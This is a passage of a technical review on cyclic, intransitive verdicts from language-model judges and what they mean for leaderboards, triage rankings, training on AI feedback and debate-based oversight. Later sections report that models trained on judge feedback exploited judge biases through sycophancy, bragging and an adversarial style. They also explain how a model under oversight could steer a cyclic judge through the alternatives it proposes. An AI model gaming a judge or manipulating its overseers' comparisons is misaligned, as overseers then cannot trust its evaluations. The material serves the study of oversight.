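The round robin corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. Human voters ranked Yi-34B 17th of the 20 models, for example, but it placed 7th on AlpacaEval. The round robin moved it only to 8th, and length control moved it to 14th under both methods. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting a consistent preference for longer answers, which produces no cycles.

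Don-Yehiya and colleagues found an even smaller benefit. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the round robin correlated with the human ranking at 0.495, compared with an average of 0.480 for the 22 single baselines. The round robin's main advantage may be that it avoids the risk of choosing a bad baseline.

In a complete round robin, where every pair of models has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores always rank the models in the same order as their average win rates. *DashArena* (2026), a model-judged benchmark for building data dashboards, had nearly complete comparisons of eight models and got the same order from both methods. The fit can matter in other settings. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tested individual judges on summaries and found that Bradley–Terry scores usually gave better rankings than averages of the judges' probabilities.

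In a round robin, each model's rank also depends on which other models take part. In the earlier example, A beats B 52% of the time, so A ranks first if they are the only two models. Once C joins, A's average win rate is 56% and B's is 59%, so B moves ahead of A even though neither model has changed.

### A cheaper schedule

Because round robins are expensive, Xu and colleagues designed a cheaper schedule called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. It borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. SWIM builds the ranking one model at a time:

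1. Start the list with one randomly chosen model.
2. Pick a new model at random and compare it with a random model from the list on every instruction.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to get a provisional score for the newcomer.
4. Compare the newcomer with the model whose score is closest to its own, leaving out the opponents it has already met, and update the scores.
5. Repeat step 4 until the newcomer has had about log₂(s) opponents, where s is the number of models already on the list. Then add it to the list and return to step 2.

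By this rule, ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a round robin and 19 for a fixed baseline. Adding a 21st model takes 5 pairings, compared with 20 for a round robin. Without length control, SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round robin did, and both did better than AlpacaEval.

SWIM concentrates on closely matched models, where a comparison is most informative but the judge is also most likely to be inconsistent. It also gives models unequal numbers of comparisons, which may be a weakness. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons.

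### How leaderboards rank models in 2026

The first step of the argument still holds for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. It does not hold for two of the best-known general leaderboards.

Arena (formerly LMArena) ranks models by human votes on many different pairings. When LMArena released its Bradley–Terry code, it explained that the code reweights the data to treat models with few battles fairly. Arena also publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold given the uncertainty in the scores, and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap. This discourages readers from treating a swap in rank between near-tied models as meaningful, whatever caused it.

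Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, and only one, AA-Briefcase, uses pairwise verdicts. AA-Briefcase gives models long office projects and makes up 15% of the index. For each comparison of two submissions, the evaluators draw one judge from a panel of three. They fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. As in GDPval-AA, the reference model only sets the scale. However, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so two models may have ratings based on different sets of opponents.

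Comparing models with a fixed baseline still makes sense when the baseline itself is of interest. In GDPval, as Epoch AI describes it, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The result shows how often the model matches or beats the professional, and transitivity has to be assumed only if someone uses the win rates to rank the models against one another.

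### Coherence and stability in triage

The stakes are higher when a judge ranks people for scarce help. Pokharel and colleagues studied such rankings for homeless households and emergency patients. In each run, a judge compared a new random 40% of all pairs, and an algorithm combined its verdicts into a ranking.

Coherence within a run doesn't guarantee stability between runs, or vice versa. A judge that made up a new random ranking for each run would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. If a judge instead gave the same cyclic verdicts every time, the final ranking could be the same in every run.

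In the table, the percentage is the cycle rate, converted from the published coefficients of consistency. The second figure is Kendall's correlation between the rankings from two runs.

| Cases | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people | 2.1%, 0.923 | 3.7%, 0.887 | 4.0%, 0.925 |
| 698 families | 3.4%, 0.880 | 4.6%, 0.885 | 5.2%, 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | 2.5%, 0.895 | 4.0%, 0.896 | 4.5%, 0.897 |

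Qwen was the most stable judge and the least coherent in all three groups, while Llama was the most coherent. Qwen's lead in stability was substantial for families but less than 0.003 for young people and emergency patients. In a fourth group, of 325 single adults, Qwen was again the most stable but ranked second in coherence. The two measures can therefore rank judges differently, but these results are weak evidence that Qwen is generally more stable.

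The rankings became more stable as the researchers added cases and each case took part in more comparisons. The cycle rate stayed roughly constant, unlike that of the evenly spaced Bradley–Terry judge described earlier. Collecting more comparisons can therefore make a ranking more repeatable without making the judge more coherent.

Pokharel and colleagues recommend testing a judge on a complete round robin of about 30 cases before using it on a long list. More comparisons won't fix verdicts that contain many cycles, but they should help if there are few cycles and the rankings differ between runs. Many cycles need not rule out a judge, though, because in the researchers' simulations longer lists gave more accurate rankings at the same level of coherence.

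Stronger judges may behave differently. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their answers occasionally named one case as the priority but gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used a second language model to determine the intended choice.

### Decisions about single cases

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on individual questions, but argue that averaging over a whole benchmark gives a good enough approximation. The evidence mostly supports them for leaderboards. Strict cycles are rare and largely cancel out, and the choice of judge or a bias towards long answers can affect rankings far more.

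This defence does not cover decisions about single cases. If three households compete for one place and the judge's verdicts form a cycle, there are no other questions to outweigh it, and the place may go to whichever household the judge compares last. Pokharel and colleagues object that a person's rank then depends on arbitrary details of how the contradictions are resolved. The same problem arises when a judge picks the best of a few answers to one question.

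The objection is weaker for long lists. Each of the 698 families took part in about 280 comparisons per run, so a single cycle could hardly change a family's rank. Still, two runs with Llama as the judge ordered about 6% of all pairs of families differently. A family near the cut-off could receive housing after one run but not after the next. An agency could find such families by repeating the run and checking who crosses the cut-off, but not by counting cycles.

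## AI feedback: training a model on verdicts that do not form a ranking

A leaderboard averages verdicts over hundreds of questions, so most cycles cancel out. In training, the verdicts on each prompt determine which answers the model becomes more likely to give, and the judge then compares the updated model's answers. Inconsistent verdicts can therefore affect later training data as well as the current result.

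AI feedback dates from Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. The judge picked whichever of two answers better followed a principle from a written list, the "constitution". The reward model learned from these verdicts and from human verdicts about helpfulness. According to *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), more recent models trained with pairwise AI feedback include Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

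Some developers now skip the reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others in the group. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If firm verdicts on a group of three answers form a cycle, all three get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Using a reward model can be worse than this, because developers often train it on incomplete comparisons.

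### Fitting scores to a cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences only if they contain no cycle. If they do contain a cycle, what the model learns depends on which pairs are in its training data.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 90% of calls, B to C in 60%, and C to A in 60%. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first response is preferred to the second. If the data contain only the pairs AB and BC, A's fitted score is ln 9 = 2.20 above B's, and B's is ln 1.5 = 0.41 above C's. A's score is then 2.60 above C's, so the reward model predicts that A beats C 93% of the time, although the judge prefers A to C only 40% of the time.

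| Pairs in the training data | Learned ranking | Prediction | Judge's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and BC | A, B, C | A beats C 93% | 40% |
| BC and CA | B, C, A | B beats A 69% | 10% |
| CA and AB | C, A, B | C beats B 93% | 40% |
| All three, equally often | A, C, B | A beats B 70%, A beats C 60%, C beats B 60% | 90%, 40%, 40% |

If the training data covers only two of the three pairs, the scores fit it perfectly, so the developer sees no sign of a problem in the training results. If it covers all three, the fitted ranking is A, C, B, which agrees with the judge's majority choice on only one pair. The ranking A, B, C would agree on two, but B loses to A so heavily that the fit puts B last.

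Comparison data are often incomplete. If a developer collects two answers per prompt, as in Constitutional AI, no prompt has the three answers needed for a cycle. But the reward model still has to generalise across prompts, so A, B and C can stand for kinds of answer, such as terse, thorough and cautious. If terse answers are often compared with thorough ones but rarely with cautious ones, the reward model has to infer how terse and cautious answers compare.

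### When the model chooses its own opponents

Some training methods use the preferences directly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed one called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). For a single prompt, its solution has a simple form:

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) × exp(β Σ_j μ(j) P(i,j))

π(i) is the probability that the trained model gives answer i, and π_ref(i) is the same probability for a reference model, usually the model before training. P(i,j) is the probability that the judge prefers i to j, μ(j) is the share of answer j in the comparison data, and β sets how strongly training responds to the preferences. The sum is the average win rate of answer i against the answers in the data.

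In the example above, if 80% of the answers in the data are A and 10% each are B and C, the average win rates are 53% for A, 19% for B and 57% for C, so training favours C. If the model shifts towards C and the next round's data are 80% C and 10% each A and B, the averages are 46% for A, 54% for B and 50% for C, so training favours B. If the data then become 80% B and 10% each A and C, A has the highest average, at 81%. Training can therefore move the model from A to C, then to B, and back to A.

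Chen and colleagues worked out when this happens for a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability ½ + a. Let λ be the share of comparison data that comes from the current model, and α the degree to which the reference model follows the current one. The model oscillates and never settles if it starts near, but not exactly at, an even mixture and

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

With a fixed reference (α = 0) and all data from the current model (λ = 1), a 60% cycle causes oscillation only if β exceeds about 17, and a 90% cycle only if β exceeds about 4. If developers replace the reference with the current model after every round (α = 1), any cycle makes training oscillate. Keeping a fixed reference, mixing in older data and making smaller updates all help prevent oscillation.

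They also simulated the process on 118 cyclic sets of preferences among four answers. Oscillations grew as α or βλ increased. The preferences came from human ratings of real answers, but the researchers chose a random criterion for each pair, which tends to produce cycles. They trained no language model, so the simulations do not show how often real training runs oscillate.

The choice of pairs can matter even when the preferences contain no cycle. Chen and colleagues prove that for some transitive preferences, changing the mix of answers in the data can move the best answer to any rank except the last. Only strong stochastic transitivity guarantees the right order for every mix, just as it guarantees the same leaderboard for every baseline. But repeated training on preferences that meet this condition can make the model give nearly the same answer every time, so removing cycles doesn't by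 itself make repeated training safe.

### Near-ties and biases

Training also gives the judge some of its hardest comparisons, because all the answers in a group usually come from one model. The same is true of Sage's hard set, where every judge flipped its verdicts more often than on the easy set. The comparisons probably become harder still as training narrows the range of the model's answers.

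Liu and colleagues tested judges on sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. GPT-5.2's verdicts contained a cycle in 5.0% of sets and DeepSeek-V3.2's in 8.2%. Four answers form four triples, at most two of which can be cyclic, so roughly 1% to 4% of triples were cyclic, in line with the rates for older judges. RewardBench 2 mixes correct and incorrect answers, so groups of answers sampled from one model may well produce more cycles.

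A wrong verdict on two nearly equal answers does little harm. Random errors mostly cancel out across prompts, as on a leaderboard, but a consistent bias does not, and the model can learn to exploit it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes such exploitation as the limiting factor in long training runs on AI feedback, with sycophancy and bragging among the results.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters learned from a pairwise judge and then scored about as well as OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard. It had learned an adversarial writing style that the judge preferred. A judge could reliably prefer such writing and still give perfectly transitive verdicts.

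### Training without a ranking

If the preferences contain a cycle, there may be no single best answer, but there is always a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. Researchers call this mixture the von Neumann winner. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that social choice theorists have studied it since the 1960s under the name "maximal lotteries".

This approach treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, meaning a probability for every possible answer, and the judge compares an answer drawn from each. The von Neumann winner is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. If both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by switching to another policy.

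For the three-answer cycle, we can find it from the margins by which each win rate exceeds one half: 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C, and 0.1 for C over A. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three answers. The mixture must break even against each answer:

- against A: 0.1c − 0.4b = 0
- against B: 0.4a − 0.1c = 0
- against C: 0.1b − 0.1a = 0

So a = b and c = 4a, which gives A and B one sixth each and C two thirds. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and A beats B heavily. The reward model fitted to all three pairs would instead put A first.

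*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed training language models towards such an equilibrium. It also showed that policies can form a cycle even if the judge ranks every answer perfectly. Suppose the answers are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and another from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The von Neumann winner among all possible policies is to answer 9 every time, and with any coherent judge the equilibrium is likewise to give the best answer.

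Swamy and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can approach the equilibrium by playing against itself. The model writes several answers, and each answer's reward is its share of wins against the others. This is the same group win rate that developers use with GRPO. Each answer gets a single number, but that number changes as the model's other answers change, so training isn't tied to a fixed ranking. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a different algorithm for approaching the same equilibrium. In games with cycles, the average of all the policies over training usually approaches the equilibrium, while the current policy may keep circling it.

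Another approach changes the reward model. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model of 2024 gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, we can picture the answers as points on a circle, where each answer beats every other answer less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced answers then form a cycle, with each beating the next one clockwise.

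This picture also shows a weakness. No answer can beat all three, because they cannot all lie within half a turn of it. More dimensions help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which no answer can beat every member. Their model therefore adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part.

The three-answer example splits this way. In log-odds, the scores are 0.6 for A, 0 for C and −0.6 for B, and the cyclic part adds 1.0 to each of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The scores alone favour A over C by 0.6, but the cyclic part puts C ahead by 0.4, which corresponds to the judge's 60% preference for C.

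The combined model outperformed both the Bradley–Terry model and the general preference model on RewardBench 2, by 1.23% with a small Gemma model. It did especially well on questions with several equally good answers. The benchmark measures agreement with known labels, so the gain doesn't show that the cyclic part captured real cycles.

### What the equilibrium costs

The equilibrium in the example gives B one time in six, even though the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time. B is in the mixture because it beats C, but that does not help a user who receives B. If B contained dangerous advice, a developer would hardly accept it just because it beats C.

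The equilibrium can also change abruptly when a verdict is close to even. Suppose C beats A 51% of the time instead of 60%. The mixture is then 20% A, 2% B and 78% C. If the figure falls to 49%, A beats both of the others and the equilibrium is always A, although average win rates barely change. A difference of 2 percentage points is within the error of a few dozen calls to a judge, so an exact equilibrium can depend on noise. Most practical methods penalise the model for moving away from a reference, which makes the change less abrupt.

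### Back to Blackwell

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine this approach with modern model judges. It starts from two possible sources of cycles: a judge may be inconsistent on a single criterion, or it may become inconsistent when it combines several criteria into one verdict.

To measure both, they took 100 prompts, each with its own checklist, and had Qwen3-14B compare answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One version of the judge received the whole checklist and gave an overall verdict. Another judged each item separately. For each version, they counted how often the verdicts contained a cycle of any length, and how often no answer beat all the others. A cycle among weak answers can still leave one answer that beats all the others, so the second measure matters more for finding the best answer.

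With enough answers per prompt, both versions often produced cycles. Judging items separately lowered both measures but did not bring either to zero.

The increase with the number of answers is partly arithmetic, because larger sets contain more triples that could be cyclic. If each verdict were a coin flip, 50% of sets of four and 94% of sets of eight would have no overall winner. The separate-item results are averages over single items, so they don't show that the combined verdicts would be coherent. Three consistent criteria can produce a cycle when a judge counts how many each answer wins, as in the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and completeness.

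For this reason, Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the items. Their algorithm, PROSPER, looks for a policy that does well on its worst item against a strong opponent. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the original model each write several answers to a prompt.
2. The judge compares the current model's answers with the original's on every checklist item.
3. For each item, the algorithm calculates the current model's win rate against the original's answers, giving more weight to the answers that are hardest to beat.
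4. It picks the item on which the current model does worst.
5. It trains the model to favour answers that do well on that item, using the same weights.

The weighting comes from an imaginary opponent that may choose its answers freely but pays a penalty for differing from the original model. If p(y) is the current model's win rate against answer y on some item, its value on that item is

−β ln E[exp(−p(y)/β)]

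where E is the average over the original model's answers and β is the size of the penalty. For example, suppose the current model beats one answer 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, and both are equally likely. With a very large β, the value is the plain average, 0.65. With β = 0.1, it is 0.47, because the opponent mostly picks the harder answer. This formula spares the developers from training a second model as the opponent. With several criteria, ordinary self-play loses its guarantee, because it matters which player moves first.

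They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared PROSPER with RLCF, an earlier method that scores each answer on each item and takes a weighted sum of the scores. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER, one with a single overall verdict and one with the original model as a fixed opponent. The table gives the results for the larger model, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

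| Training method | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style control | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.6 | 45.0 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

On 500 held-out prompts, the judge used in training preferred PROSPER's answers to those of the original model about three quarters of the time, and to those of RLCF about two thirds. The average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

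PROSPER clearly beats RLCF, but the two methods differ in too many ways to credit the gain to PROSPER's handling of cycles. RLCF uses separate scores instead of pairwise verdicts, and it uses a different training algorithm. The published RLCF model scored 28.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, higher than the table suggests. PROSPER also trains only on the pairs of answers with the largest differences in estimated benefit, which removes many of the near-ties where cycles are most common.

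The version with a fixed opponent is a closer comparison. It rewards an answer for its average win rate against the original model, so within each round its rewards form a ranking. Full PROSPER beat it by 0.6 to 4.2 points with the larger model and by about 1 point on every measure with the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues report one score per method and no spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. A stronger opponent could also help even if the verdicts contained no cycles, because a model learns little from beating answers it already beats easily.

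### Do cycles harm the trained model?

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by removing cycles before training. Their method ranks the answers mainly by wins minus losses, deletes every verdict that contradicts the ranking, and then recalculates each answer's wins minus losses to use as its reward. They used 1,000 user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and trained each model five times.

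Qwen3-14B's Arena-Hard score rose from 49.1 before training to 51.6 after training on ordinary win rates, cycles included, and to 52.9 with the cycles removed. For Qwen3-8B, trained with a different algorithm, the scores were 49.2, 51.9 and 52.5. Both models improved even when the verdicts contained cycles, and removing the cycles added another 1.3 and 0.6 points. Given the spread between runs, neither of these additional gains is statistically significant at the 5% level.

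Other results from the same experiments suggest that run-to-run noise is about as large as the effect. The researchers report two scores for the win-rate method on Qwen3-14B, 51.6 and 50.6, under what appears to be the same set-up. They also tested HodgeRank, which fits one score per answer by least squares, and it reached 52.5. If the judge names a winner for every pair, HodgeRank's scores are win rates on another scale, and GRPO removes differences of scale. The two methods should differ only because of ties, so much of the 0.9-point gap between 51.6 and 52.5 may be chance.

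Liu and colleagues also compared four prompts for the judge, and a developer who chose the one with the fewest cycles would have picked the least accurate. That prompt produced cycles in 2.3% of sets and was 76.8% accurate, while the prompt with the most cycles, in 6.7% of sets, was the most accurate, at 85.7%. The researchers explain that cautious prompts lead the judge to declare more ties, which leaves fewer strict verdicts to form cycles.

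A stronger test would be to train models on the same prompts and answers, with the same number of verdicts, and vary only how many of the verdicts form cycles. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this. Their results are compatible with cycles doing a little harm or none.

### Noise or disagreement

Liu and colleagues treat cycles as random errors. On that view, a single score is useful because it pools evidence from many comparisons and discards the contradictions. A single score also gives training a fixed direction. *TAME* (2026), which presents a method for deciding which changes a self-improving system should keep, illustrates this with a cycle like the one in the example about accuracy, clarity and completeness. A system that accepts any change that wins in most categories can go round the cycle forever, but a system that accepts a change only if the average rises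 never enters it.

Scores can also help because they carry more detail. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that training on judges' ratings of answers produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. A cycle removes this kind of detail from win rates by making different answers look equal.

The opposing view is that a cycle can reflect a real conflict. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) therefore uses an equilibrium to represent preferences pooled from many people. A judge that acts as if it had several latent orderings may reproduce such a conflict. Fitting one score resolves the conflict without disclosing it, and the outcome can depend on which pairs were in the data. An equilibrium avoids that dependence but treats mistakes as preferences. If A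 is the best answer and the judge's 60% preference for C over A is a bias, the equilibrium selects A only one time in six.

A single score is probably the better default for most training, because strict cycles are rare and occur mostly among answers of similar quality. The case for an equilibrium is stronger if the same cycle recurs under new wordings and in both orders, and if the answers differ in values as well as correctness. Developers can look for such cases before training by having the judge compare every pair in some sets of three answers, fitting the reward model to two of the pairs, and checking its prediction for the third. In the example, the reward model would predict 93% for the third pair, while the judge's actual rate is 40%.

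## Debate and other oversight that ends in a judge's verdict

A reward model scores every answer on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. A debate judge only has to decide which of two debaters won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game, which gives each debater a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

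### The argument from incoherence

The argument that incoherent judges make debate unsafe has four steps:

1. Debate is safe only if the judge usually sides with the debater who is telling the truth.
2. Model judges' verdicts sometimes form cycles.
3. A judge whose verdicts form cycles can't be relied on to side with the truthful debater.
4. Therefore debate with a model judge is unsafe.

The first premise is sound, and the second is true, although strict cycles are rare. The third is wrong because a cycle needs verdicts on at least three pairs of answers, and a debate between two answers produces only one verdict. Suppose a question has one true answer and three false ones. A judge could prefer the true answer to each false one, and so correctly decide every debate between them, even if its preferences among the false answers formed a cycle.

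When a judge's verdicts on the true answer and two false ones form a cycle, the true answer beats one false answer and loses to the other, so the judge gets one of those two debates wrong. If a share r of such triples are cycles, the judge is wrong in at least r/2 of the debates between the true answer and a false one. Cycle rates of 1% to 4% therefore imply a minimum error rate of 0.5% to 2%. The model judges in the debate experiments below were wrong about 10% to 24% of the time, so a low cycle rate would reveal little about their accuracy.

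A single debate requires that the outcome not depend on who speaks first. Irving and colleagues tested a simple version in which two players argued about which digit an image showed. The players revealed six pixels, one at a time, to a weak image classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels from the debate. The honest player won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. The gap was much wider when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, with the honest player winning 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second.

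The rules create this advantage by letting the second player respond to the first. Language model judges can add their own bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that speaking order affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a debate judge more than that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once, holding a second debate with the order reversed, or giving one side a points handicap, as in Go.

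### When debaters choose their own answers

Transitivity can matter even with two debaters if they are free to choose their answers. Irving and colleagues use the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" and assume that the judge can rank pairs of destinations. If Alice speaks first and names a poor destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so Alice can win only by naming the best.

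Suppose instead that the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii. Alice then loses whatever she says, because Bob can always name the destination that beats hers. Training on such debates would reward Bob for speaking second and give Alice no reason to prefer one answer to another. But if one destination beats all the others, Alice can win by naming it, even if the judge's preferences among the rest form cycles.

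The third premise is therefore more plausible for questions of taste or policy, where there may be no answer that beats all the others. On a question of fact, a competent judge should prefer the true answer to any alternative.

Irving and colleagues also worried about a different kind of cycle, which could happen during training even with a perfectly coherent judge. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, at which point one of them could go back to lying and win for a while.

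### Knockouts

An overseer with three candidate answers, T, F and G, might hold a knockout, in which two answers meet in a debate and the winner meets the third. Suppose the judge prefers T to F in 90% of debates, F to G in 80%, and G to T in 60%. The table gives T's chance of winning under this judge and under a coherent judge that differs only in preferring T to G in 60% of debates.

| Answer that sits out the first debate | T wins, cyclic judge | T wins, coherent judge |
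|---|---|---|
| T | 80% | 84% |
| F | 36% | 54% |
| G | 36% | 54% |

The bracket matters with both judges, because an answer that sits out the first debate has one fewer chance to lose. But if the overseer repeats each debate many times and uses the majority result, this removes the effect of chance, and T wins every bracket with the coherent judge. With the cyclic judge, the bracket then fully determines the winner. As in the wine-stain example, the answer that sits out the first debate always wins, so T wins only one bracket in three.

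The overseer can check for this problem without running a debate between every pair of answers. An answer that beats every other one will win any bracket, so the overseer only needs to run debates between the knockout's winner and the answers it hasn't yet faced. With eight answers, the knockout takes seven debates and the check takes four more. If the winner loses any of those four, no answer beats all the others, and the bracket influenced the result.

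### Money pumps and agendas

In 1955, the philosophers Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the best-known argument that cyclic preferences are harmful. They imagined a man choosing between three university jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the higher rank outweighs a small loss of salary. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. A department head can then run what philosophers call a money pump, offering him one swap after another, each for a small fee, until he is back in his original job with less money.

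The argument assumes that the man is willing to pay for each swap, that his preferences stay the same, and that he considers each offer on its own, without anticipating the next. It also assumes that somebody makes the offers in the right order.

In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a more general result about committees that vote on policies varying along at least two dimensions, where each member honestly votes for the policy closer to their own ideal. Unless there is a policy that no other can defeat, a chair who controls the agenda can lead the committee from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

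Suppose three members' ideal policies are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the current policy is (1, 1). Each proposal in the table defeats the one above it.

| Policy | Distance from member 1's ideal | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | – |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2 and 3 |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | 1 and 2 |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 1 and 3 |
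| (6.7, 6.7) | 9.48 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 2 and 3 |

A majority approved every step, yet all three members like the last policy much less than the first. To find each proposal, the chair starts by reflecting the current policy across the line through two members' ideal points. The reflection is as far from each ideal point as the current policy is, so both members will vote for a point slightly closer to the line. By repeating this, the chair can move the policy as far away as they like.

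The judge described earlier, which prefers whichever answer wins on two of three criteria, could behave like this committee, but a judge that adds up its scores on the criteria could not. A judge that ignored gains smaller than 0.15 would also reject the sequence in the table, because every winning proposal there brings its supporters less than 0.15 closer to their ideals, though it might not reject every other such sequence.

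The assumption about payment does not apply to a judge, which owns nothing and so loses nothing when its verdicts form a cycle. Any harm falls on the people who rely on it. The assumption that each choice is made alone fits a judge better than it fits a person. A person might notice the pattern and refuse the next swap, but a judge that sees each pair in a new prompt has no record of its earlier verdicts. Random variation in the verdicts might interrupt a sequence, but it offers little protection if someone can resubmit the same proposal.

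The assumption about control matters most, because the judge doesn't choose its own comparisons and the risk depends on who does. If the overseer draws up the pairs at random before seeing any verdicts, a cycle can make the outcome arbitrary, but nobody is steering it. If the model under oversight proposes the alternatives, it can steer the outcome just as the committee's chair can. It can do so without planning to, because training reinforces whatever proposals win. The cycle rates reported earlier come from answers that nobody had selected to exploit the judge, so a model that searches for cycles might find many more.

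### Revision loops

Some systems improve an answer by repeatedly revising it and keeping whichever version a judge prefers. As the previous section noted, such a system can cycle through the same versions forever.

The three wine-stain answers from the first section show how. The system starts with the two-line answer, A. It replaces the cold water with a stronger recipe, which gives C, and the judge prefers C to A. It adds the warning and the chemistry, which gives B, and the judge prefers B to C. It then cuts the text back to two lines, which gives A again, and the judge prefers A to B. The system has logged three improvements and ended with its original answer.

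The result can also be worse than the original. Suppose the last revision leaves out the instruction to rinse the shirt. The judge might still prefer this version to B because it is short, even though it would prefer the original A to both. This is a money pump in which the system loses quality instead of money.

Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the loss. A stricter rule accepts a revision only if it beats every version accepted so far. The system can then never return to an earlier version, because that version would have to beat itself. But the number of comparisons grows with each revision, and a single wrong verdict can block a real improvement.

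### Sub-claims that must fit together

Some arguments are too long for a judge to assess in one debate. In recursive debate, one debater divides a claim into sub-claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a question simple enough for the judge. A dishonest debater can exploit the process by choosing sub-claims that nobody can check. For example, it might claim that a very large number has no factors and divide this into claims that there are none in each of several ranges. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can work out which.

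In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the debaters different roles. The prover divides a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover then says whether the estimator's probability for the original claim was too high or too low, and picks a sub-claim for the next round. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with the old one in the direction the prover named. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

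Suppose a code change is safe only if three sub-claims are all true. The estimator first gives the change a 90% chance of being safe, then gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The sub-claim estimates imply that the change has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of being safe. The prover can point out that 90% was too high and expect a reward proportional to the difference of 0.17. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range the same small chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't find a large error.

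The protocol therefore directly tests whether the estimator is coherent, but not whether the judge is. Coherence here means that the probability of a claim fits the probabilities of its parts, which is different from transitivity.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid being beaten by a dishonest prover without vastly more computation. An honest prover can also win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

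The number ρ measures instability. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. The claim that one answer beats nine others has a ρ of 9. It is more fragile because it fails if any of its nine sub-claims fails. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of 1, this is 1/16 for the drug claim and 1/81 for the claim about the answers.

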